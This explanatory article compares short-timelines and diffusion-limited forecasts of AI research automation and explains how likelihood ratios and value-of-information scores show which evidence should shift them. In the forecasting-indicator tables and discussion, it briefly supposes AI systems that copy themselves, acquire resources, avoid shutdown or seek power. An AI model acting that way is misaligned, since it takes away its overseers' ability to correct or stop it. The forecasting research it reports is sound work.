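# Evidence That Would Shift Forecasts Between Rapid AI Research Automation and Slow, Adoption-Limited Change

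## What do the short-timelines and diffusion-limited views claim?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) differ most over how soon, and by what route, it will change the world. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable systems. Their researchers think of ways to improve training, write code to test them, run experiments on large clusters of chips and decide what to try next. AI already does part of this work. If it did most of it, each generation of systems would help build the next, and progress could be faster than human researchers could achieve alone. Forecasters disagree about whether that will happen soon and how much it would change outside the laboratories.

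People who hold the short-timelines view expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and progress to speed up sharply after that. People who hold the diffusion-limited view expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, because reliability, organisational change and adoption limit the pace. The best-known statements of both views appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that runs from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to machines far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. Two weeks later, *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued the opposing case.

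### From automated coding to a changed economy

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI that is good at AI research. The scenario expresses the resulting speedup as a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in a week with AI's help as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

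| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solves well-specified coding problems, needs careful management | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Comes close to top experts at building experiments, but chooses them like a below-average company scientist | 3x |
| March 2027 | Codes better than the best human, faster and more cheaply | 4x |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research under high-level human direction | 10x |
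| September 2027 | Surpasses every human at AI research | about 50x |

In one short-timelines scenario, AI automates coding first, partly because a computer can check whether a program works, which gives training a clear signal. By March 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of its coding system, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still need chips and each extra coder adds less than the one before.

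In the scenario, the explosion requires research taste as well as automated coding. Research taste is the ability to choose which experiments to run and draw the right conclusions from them. AI still lacks it, and automated coding is used mainly to build training exercises for it. Taste is harder to train than coding because feedback comes late and examples are scarce. Once AI has it, human researchers are no longer the bottleneck, and the multiplier rises from 4 to 50 in six months.

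Even then, capability advances less than 50 times as fast, because Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute only about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms. They attribute the other half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. This fivefold increase is the acceleration, which is the current rate of capability progress divided by the earlier rate.

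In the scenario, wide economic effects come last. OpenBrain starts selling a cheap version of its system in July 2027, and companies nearly stop hiring new programmers. In 2028 a superintelligent successor directs the building of factories in special zones where governments have waived the usual rules, and by the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. Some barriers remain, such as the US drug regulator's slow approval of new medicines. The AI overcomes most of the others because it is a better engineer, manager and lobbyist than the people who would otherwise have to fit it into existing institutions.

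The timeline in *AI 2027* has wide error bars. The scenario allows a year for AI to go from capable research engineer to superhuman performance at every task, but the forecasters thought this could happen up to five times slower or faster. At publication, 2027 was their single most likely year, and their median dates were later. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, added a preliminary July 2026 count to their earlier assessment in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It put measurable progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

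### Three milestones

Kokotajlo and several of his co-authors now publish regular forecasts as the AI Futures Project, and they have defined the scenario's terms more precisely. Two of their three main milestones describe a choice a company would make.

The first is the Automated Coder (AC). A leading AI company reaches it when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduced nearly this wording. Layoffs are a poor sign of whether AC has arrived, because a company can pass this test and still employ all its engineers. Engineers and AI together may do better than either alone.

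The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The human side of that comparison is hypothetical because all leading laboratories now use AI. SAR differs from AC mainly in research taste.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including law, medicine and management as well as machine learning. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of the whole sequence, describes its step from research skill to general skill as very rough. In some of the model's runs, superintelligence follows SAR within months. In others, the feedback loop fizzles out and further progress has to wait for more computing power. The outcome depends heavily on whether AI's research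 taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

All three milestones concern what AI can do. A TED-AI could exist in a data centre while most hospitals and law firms carried on as before. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters neglect this gap between capability and adoption.

### Why the diffusion-limited view expects decades

Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a "normal" technology alongside electricity and the internet, and they expect it to matter on that scale. They reject the idea that AI will change society as fast as the technology improves.

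The diffusion-limited view divides the path from new AI methods to widespread use into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into usable products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process by which use spreads, often with changes to organisations, norms and laws. In an example from a review in the law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading law firms to take up the tool en masse. On this view, each stage has its own limits on speed, and faster invention does not ease the limits on the other three.

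Safety concerns limit how quickly AI is adopted where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal risk and child protection. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, shows why caution persists. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

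Elsewhere the limit is how fast organisations change. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers, which they had to work out by experiment. This history is good evidence about how human organisations absorb a technology, but weaker evidence about a technology that could itself plan the new factory and train the staff, as the short-timelines view expects AI to do.

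Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this objection by arguing that capability itself depends on feedback from real use. AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours because it could play against itself at no risk. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for improving the software. That process took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may also have to learn it sector by sector or even firm by firm, and privacy rules restrict how much of what is learned at one firm can be used at another. Some knowledge, for instance about drugs or economic policy, comes only from experiments on people, and societies will limit how many of these can be run.

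This seems to apply less to AI research than to driving. A failed experiment wastes computing time but hurts nobody, results usually come back as numbers, and the company that builds the tool is also its first user. In those respects the work looks more like chess. But research taste is closer to the other kind of learning, because feedback is slow and data is scarce, as the scenario acknowledges.

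Narayanan and Kapoor say that impacts would be slow even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast. They later wrote, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems and better technical design cannot remove them. They concluded that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and a breakthrough should not make anyone less so. But they conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly builds better versions of itself.

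### Two questions and three cases

The dispute mixes the question of how soon AI will automate AI research with the question of how soon the wider economy will change. Taken strictly, the short-timelines view answers the first question and the diffusion-limited view answers the second, so the two views do not directly contradict each other.

In the *fast on both* scenario, AI companies reach SAR within a few years, TED-AI follows, and the economy changes soon afterwards. *AI 2027* describes this scenario, with the advances in AI causing the economic change.

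*Fast research, slow adoption.* AI companies reach SAR just as soon, but hospitals, courts and factories take one to several decades to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about impacts allows for this, but they warn against treating it as a compromise, because the two worldviews rest on different accounts of cause and effect and mixing them risks inconsistency. For example, if adoption is slow because AI is unreliable or cannot learn a firm's unwritten knowledge, then a TED-AI would by definition overcome much of the delay. The scenario is consistent only if research automation stalls before TED-AI, or if the main barriers are ones that greater skill cannot remove, such as the time patients take to respond in a clinical trial or the need for a legislature to vote.

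*Slow on both.* AI does more and more of the coding, but research taste or the supply of chips for experiments holds back the rest of the research, and the economy adjusts over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor lean this way. They expect AI development to keep becoming gradually more automated, with no single moment of take-off. They also doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, whose analysis of over a billion citations found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

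Neither group defends the remaining combination, in which research automation is slow but today's systems transform the economy quickly.

### Where the two camps agree and where they part

In November 2025 members of both groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed for one side, and Narayanan and Kapoor for the other. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini was the organiser and wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

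They define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and work together at least as well as top humans, which is close to TED-AI. They all accept that before strong AGI, AI behaves like a normal technology. When it automates one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so overall progress speeds up without exploding. They also accept that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it within a decade.

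They expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within a few years. They thought it possible that this would happen by 2027 or 2028 for every capability benchmark in the launch reports of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. But none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. They also thought it possible that AI would remain unfit for high-assurance settings, where even rare failures are unacceptable. These were statements about what might well happen, not firm forecasts.

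The two camps disagree about what such results would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a perfect score on a software benchmark is little evidence of whether AI can replace software engineers, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real work but think it is smaller, and they treat some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close automation is. They expect developers to fix the remaining unreliability, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take much longer. The underlying disagreement is about feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any laboratory can produce strong AGI by scaling up models, because they think strong AGI has to develop through contact with the world.

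All five signatories then thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* signatories agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. That agreement no longer holds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) reported that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now expect SAR during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said they expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. Both forecasts could still come true if AI takes over research inside the laboratories before much changes outside them.

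## What makes an observation evidence for one view over the other?

An observation favours the short-timelines view over the diffusion-limited view if it is more probable under the short-timelines view. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it does so, and is the observation's probability if the short-timelines view is true divided by its probability if the diffusion-limited view is true. An observation with a ratio of 1 favours neither view, even if it is important for other reasons.

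### Updating by likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of one possibility divided by the probability of the other, so a person who gives each view 50% has odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a person's odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

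In a hypothetical example, a forecaster thinks one of the two views must be right and gives them even odds. Next year an AI will attempt a research project without help. She gives the AI a 0.6 chance of success if the short-timelines view is right and 0.2 if the diffusion-limited view is right.

| Result | Probability under the short-timelines view | Probability under the diffusion-limited view | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the short-timelines view afterwards |
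|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| AI fails | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 33% |

Success would move her odds from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Failure would move them to 1:2, or 33.3%. Before the attempt, she gives success a probability of 0.4, the average of 0.6 and 0.2. Her expected belief after the attempt is therefore 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 50%, the same as her starting belief.

If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, they already reflect the news she expects. So if she expects next year's news to push her towards short timelines on balance, she should move her forecast now. And if a success would count in favour of a view, a failure must count against it.

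The two movements can differ greatly in size, though. Suppose she had given success probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. The ratio is still 3, so success would take her to 75%, but failure would leave her at 49%, because she expected failure under either view. The absence of a dramatic event is weak evidence when neither side thought the event likely.

People who start with different probabilities can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. After a result with a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who began at 10% should move to 25%, and someone who began at 90% should move to 96%.

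A result that both camps considered equally likely doesn't favour either view, however striking it is. For example, both camps expected AI to match experts on most benchmarks within "a few years". If each gave that a probability of 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio would still be 1 if each had given it 0.02, even though the result would then astonish everyone. The timing may still be informative, since an early result would favour a camp that put more probability on the early end of "a few years".

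Narayanan and Kapoor advise against updating on new models, which amounts to giving news of any new model a likelihood ratio near 1. Anyone who accepts this advice cannot cite a disappointing model as evidence for the diffusion-limited view.

The diffusion-limited view is mainly about adoption, so it implies no probability for a benchmark score without an assumption about how fast methods improve. Research on consciousness has the same problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a joint project to test rival theories, notes that a theory may need auxiliary hypotheses to predict the result of an experiment designed to test another theory. Supporters of the first theory then have low confidence in the prediction, which usually brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

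### Adoption data and the three cases

Research automation could be fast while adoption is slow, so comparing only two possibilities is too coarse. The table below uses the three cases and gives each a starting probability of one third. It shows how probable two observations are by the end of 2029 under each case. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Observation | Fast on both | Fast research, slow adoption | Slow on both |
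|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research at a leading laboratory | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Large firms across the economy have reorganised their work around AI | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

If firms have reorganised, the probability of "fast on both" rises from 33% to 71%. If they have not, it falls to 19%, while "fast research, slow adoption" rises to 40% and "slow on both" to 42%. Adoption data barely distinguish the last two, because both predict slow adoption.

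Slow adoption is only weak evidence that research automation is far away. In this example, it lowers the total probability of fast research, with or without fast adoption, from 67% to 58%. Data from inside the laboratory help distinguish fast research from slow research, but not fast adoption from slow adoption. If AI does most of the research there, the probability of "slow on both" drops to 7%, while the two fast-research cases remain equally likely at 47% each.

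The date of an observation also matters. Even the *AI 2027* scenario puts widespread economic change last, so slow adoption in 2026 was likely in all three cases. Adoption figures from that year therefore have a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than the same figures would have after AI had automated most research.

### Features of a useful indicator

An indicator is a measurable quantity or event that is likely to turn out differently depending on which view is right. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, has run two studies looking for good indicators in a different dispute, over whether AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity by 2100. The studies show that good indicators are hard to find.

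An observation is evidence for one view over the other if it is more likely under that view, which depends on the threshold as well as the topic. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 11 people who were concerned about AI catastrophe and 11 who were sceptical whether US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 would change their forecasts. The median member of each group expected no change. Many saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, but that objection doesn't apply to a dispute about economic change. Many also thought 4% growth was unremarkable, and one pointed out that growth had exceeded it in the late 1990s. If a threshold is within the range of ordinary variation, growth could easily reach it under either view.

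An indicator should also arrive early enough to be useful. A jump in national output might separate "fast on both" from the other cases well, but most people would already have noticed the change by then.

There must also be a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. FRI's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), turned experts' loose suggestions into precise questions. For each draft, the question writers looked for ways it could resolve "yes" without the intended event, or "no" despite it. They also adjusted thresholds that made either answer too certain. "AI automates most research" would be too imprecise until someone specified whose research, and whether "most" refers to hours, tasks or results.

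Some rules are clear but can be met without the progress they were meant to detect. In 1984 a publisher released a book credited to a computer program called Racter. This would have met the milestone "an AI publishes a book", but readers were interested mainly because a computer had written it. An AI that corrected spelling mistakes in a program's documentation would count as contributing to software. Developers can also train their systems on tasks that resemble a well-known test, which makes scores rise faster than the underlying skill. If developers would do this whichever view is true, a high score becomes probable under both and the ratio shrinks towards 1.

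Using AI can also distort a measure of its ability. Once AI has handled the easy requests on a software project, the remaining ones are harder on average, so its success rate may fall even as it improves.

### Why two benchmarks may count only once

A good indicator should also be independent of the others. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two results is correct only if, under each view, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other. Benchmark results often don't meet this condition. For example, a model that gets better at writing and correcting code will probably improve on several coding tests at once.

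Suppose an AI system has a 0.6 probability of passing each of two tests under the short-timelines view and a 0.2 probability under the diffusion-limited view. If the results are independent under each view, passing both gives a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 = 9 and moves a forecaster from 50% to 90% on the short-timelines view. But if the same skill decides both results, any system that passes one test passes the other. The probability of passing both is then still 0.6 under one view and 0.2 under the other, so the ratio is 3 and the forecaster should move only to 75%.

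Most real cases lie in between. The correct ratio for the second test uses the probability of passing it given that the system passed the first. If that is 0.9 under the short-timelines view and 0.8 under the diffusion-limited view, the second pass has a ratio of only 1.125, and both passes together raise the forecaster's belief to 77%. Ten more similar tests might add little. A measurement with a different source of error, such as a record of how long projects take inside a company, could add more even if its ratio was smaller.

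Treating other people's opinions as evidence can also lead to double counting. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the most informative question for the sceptics, among those resolving by 2030, was whether expert forecasters as a group would become more worried about AI. Updating on this is reasonable, since trusted peers may have noticed something. But anyone who updates on a new result, and again on learning that colleagues have done so, has counted much of the same evidence twice.

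### Conditional trees and the value of information

FRI developed "conditional trees" to find questions whose answers would change a forecast. A tree starts from an "ultimate question" about the distant future. Its branches are earlier events, each with a probability and an estimate of how much it would change the forecast on that question.

McCaslin and colleagues took as their ultimate question whether AI would cause human extinction before 2100. In interviews of about an hour, 21 experts and three "superforecasters", forecasters with strong track records, named events that would substantially change their estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The team turned the answers into 75 questions and used one-minute forecasts to help choose a smaller set. Eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these, and 11 experts each answered some of them.

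The team scored each question by its value of information (VOI), which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Let p be the person's present forecast on the ultimate question and s the probability that the indicator question resolves "yes". Let q be the forecast after a "yes" and r the forecast after a "no". Then:

VOI = s × D(q, p) + (1 − s) × D(r, p)

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

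D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new forecast is from the old one. It is zero when the forecast does not change. The average of D over the possible answers, weighted by the chance of each, is the expected gain in the person's log score. The log score measures accuracy using the logarithm of the probability the person gave to what happened.

Raw scores are hard to compare between people because someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divided each score by its maximum possible value, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is the value of being told the answer to the ultimate question. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the indicator to remove.

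The AI research project in the first example, with p = 0.5, s = 0.4, q = 0.75 and r = 0.33, scores about 12% of the maximum. If the success probabilities were 0.03 and 0.01, the likelihood ratio for success would be the same, but the score would be only about 0.4% because success would be so unlikely. A question scores zero if its answer wouldn't change the forecast. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the code and data for the study of sceptics and concerned experts, includes a participant who puts the risk from AI at 3% whether or not AI plays a large part in major cyberattacks.

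McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Selection may account for some of this advantage, because the superforecasters who rated the questions had also helped filter the ones from the interviews, whereas the team picked the Metaculus and Manifold questions mainly for popularity.

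Here are some of the average scores, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Indicator question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI stops many people from voting, moving freely or using their money, the internet, or certain housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
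| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and aligned with human intentions | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| By 2030, AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own | 0.02% | 0.98% |

These scores concern extinction, so the ranking does not carry over to a dispute about research automation, but the gaps between the columns are relevant. The experts would learn a good deal from the arrival of human-level AI before 2040, while the superforecasters would learn almost nothing, because the two groups disagree about what would follow from it. Similarly, a result from inside an AI laboratory may be decisive for someone who thinks automated research leads to rapid change everywhere, and nearly irrelevant to someone who thinks the obstacles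 are outside the laboratory.

The experts also found late questions far more informative than early ones. Questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. Early indicators may therefore have to be weaker evidence.

The order of the questions is much less reliable than the comparison with the forecasting sites. None of the differences between individual questions within either group was statistically significant. Most of the 3.55% score in the table comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%.

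McCaslin and colleagues also tested how indicators combine by asking seven superforecasters to consider every combination of answers to four high-scoring questions. If all four events happened, their forecast of extinction would rise 10.7-fold. In the earlier survey, the average increases for the four events taken separately were 23.2-fold, 13.4-fold, 2.4-fold and 1.9-fold. Multiplying these gives an increase of more than 1,400-fold, which would push the superforecasters' original estimate of 0.25% above 100%. The two surveys averaged their answers differently and the hundredfold update inflated one of the figures, so the gap does not measure exactly how dependent the events are. But the events are clearly related. If AI had already killed a million people, for instance, it would be less surprising to learn that developers had also had to shut down a power-seeking system.

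Rosenberg and colleagues used a related measure, the "value of discrimination", which is how much the answer to a question should narrow the disagreement between two people. One of their best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The dispute over research automation should be easier to settle, because the short-timelines view predicts the main event itself within a few years.

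The method takes a lot of work, though software can now do some of it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them several months later. People would still have to judge how each answer would change their minds. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay critical of forecasts published without reasons, credits FRI with doing this best, but its author could not use FRI's list of questions to improve their own understanding of the world. A likelihood ratio is more useful with an explanation of why the two views make different predictions.

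Judgements about hypothetical events can also be unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about two AI disasters of increasing size, once in a ten-minute exercise and once in an hour-long one. In the ten-minute exercise, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they did not. In the hour-long exercise, the figures were 17% and 23%, so the disasters now lowered the estimated risk. Disasters might show that AI is dangerous, or they might frighten governments into acting, and the forecast depends on which effect a person thinks is larger.

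*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that a single probability is not always the best tool when the main problem is ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a six-sided die that has a star on one side and may have stars on up to three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six.

Forecasters can express likelihoods as ranges. If the probability of a result is between 0.5 and 0.7 under one view and between 0.1 and 0.3 under the other, the likelihood ratio is between 1.7 and 7. Someone who gave the first view a 50% chance should raise that to between 63% and 88% after seeing the result. If the two ranges overlapped, the forecaster could not be sure which view the result favoured.

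## What has changed forecasters' minds so far?

Several forecasters wrote down in advance what evidence would change their minds and have since published revised dates with their reasons, so readers can see how they responded.

### What forecasters said would move them

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), the technology writer Steve Newman described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could defend. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

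On the slow path, AI excels at self-contained problems with clear answers but struggles with the other parts of most jobs. The leading laboratories use it wherever they can, but their researchers work only twice as fast. By 2035 AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone but has not upended society. On the fast path, the training methods that work for mathematics and code also work for messier tasks, and AI takes over most of the work of running experiments. Even on this path, Newman had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

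He listed what the public should be able to see if the fast path was right:

- Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, keep improving and reach superhuman scores on very hard tests.
- The same training methods succeed on tasks without clear right and wrong answers.
- AI handles work that depends on information scattered around a company, such as drafting a marketing campaign.
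- AI makes fewer silly mistakes and becomes harder to trick.
- Many people use agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over hours with little supervision.
- Users give AI longer and longer tasks and find the results worth the wait and the cost.
- AI spreads beyond early adopters because it adapts to a job as a new employee would.
- At least one larger model improves on many fronts at once.
- Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
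- A fundamentally new technique appears about once a year, ideally one that lets AI keep learning as it works.

If AGI was only a few years away, Newman expected major progress on many of these items in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Slow adoption would count against the fast path only if the same barriers also held back AI development. But most of the items have no threshold, so two people could score the same year differently.

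Newman thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, but he left it off the list because he doubted that outsiders could observe it. In November 2026, an outside estimate of that speedup caused one of the largest revisions so far.

The Forecasting Research Institute had tried a more structured approach with its 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts in April and May 2023. Its paper, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting and online debate. Every two weeks, pairs of opponents met on a video call, summarised each other's views and looked for events that would change their minds if they happened by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

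The forecasts changed very little. The sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their forecasts.

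The questions they considered show why. The last two columns give the share of a person's uncertainty about catastrophe that the answer to each question should remove. The figures are the medians for each group from Rosenberg and colleagues.

| Event | Probability, concerned | Probability, sceptics | Information, concerned | Information, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes and deploys AI on its own by 2030 | 10% | 2% | 0.40% | 0.03% |
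| AI solves novel mathematical problems by 2030 | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their minds by 2030 | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The economy grows by more than 15% in one year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% |

The sceptics thought AI was more likely to produce new mathematics than the concerned group did, but seeing it happen would not have changed their forecasts of catastrophe. The event closest to research automation was AI writing AI. The two groups' probabilities for it differed fivefold, yet neither group expected it to change their forecasts much. They mostly disagreed about what would happen after AI became powerful. Both gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields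 by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which is also the starting point of the diffusion-limited view.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

Forecasters with short timelines have revised their dates more often, sometimes to earlier and sometimes to later. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten.

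Events later in 2025 made some other forecasters more cautious too. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains one such revision. Its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. When it did not come, full automation of AI research before 2028 seemed to require a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. Steady progress also made that trend look more dependable, which arguably raised the chance of automation by 2033, but the author gave this less weight.

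The AI Futures Project then published four revisions in less than a year.

| Date | Revision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes 3 to 5 years later than in the *AI 2027* model | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AC moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Coding ability grew faster than expected |
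| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier | New methods gave similar answers |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect SAR in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development | An estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing |

The December revision was the only one towards later dates, and little of it came from new observations. With Lifland's assumptions, the old model had predicted a "superhuman coder", a milestone close to AC, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference:

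- About two years came from a smaller effect of partial automation. The old model had ignored the way further improvements get harder to find, and a bug had made early speedups too large.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from including the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from new estimates of other quantities.

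Only 0.6 years of the revision came from AI progressing more slowly than the forecasters had assumed. They measured progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with an 80% success rate. The revision was therefore mainly evidence that the earlier forecast had been wrong, and only weak evidence that AI was progressing slowly.

Kokotajlo also listed evidence that would change his forecast next. He would shorten his timelines if time horizons kept growing at the same pace, though he thought growth would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He would treat revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and twofold or less as evidence for longer ones. He also wanted reliable measurements over time of how much AI speeds up programmers' work (coding uplift), and data on how much AI's results improve when it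 gets more time for a task.

Within four months, the first of these had shifted Kokotajlo's view. METR's newer time-horizon results led him to cut his estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Lifland cut his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

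Another part of the April revision rested on judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that AC would require an 80% time horizon of three years. He reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, without any new measurement of the horizon AC would require. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation. They reasoned that if nobody at these companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must be some evidence for it.

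In August 2026 the forecasters switched their main method from time horizons to coding uplift, but their forecast dates hardly changed. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Less than three months later, they moved much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The group called METR's report the biggest reason for their new forecast, which gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

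A 1.7x acceleration is a stronger claim than it may sound, because it refers to overall progress. Newman's slow path already had AI doubling the speed of researchers' work, but much of that uplift does not speed up overall progress.

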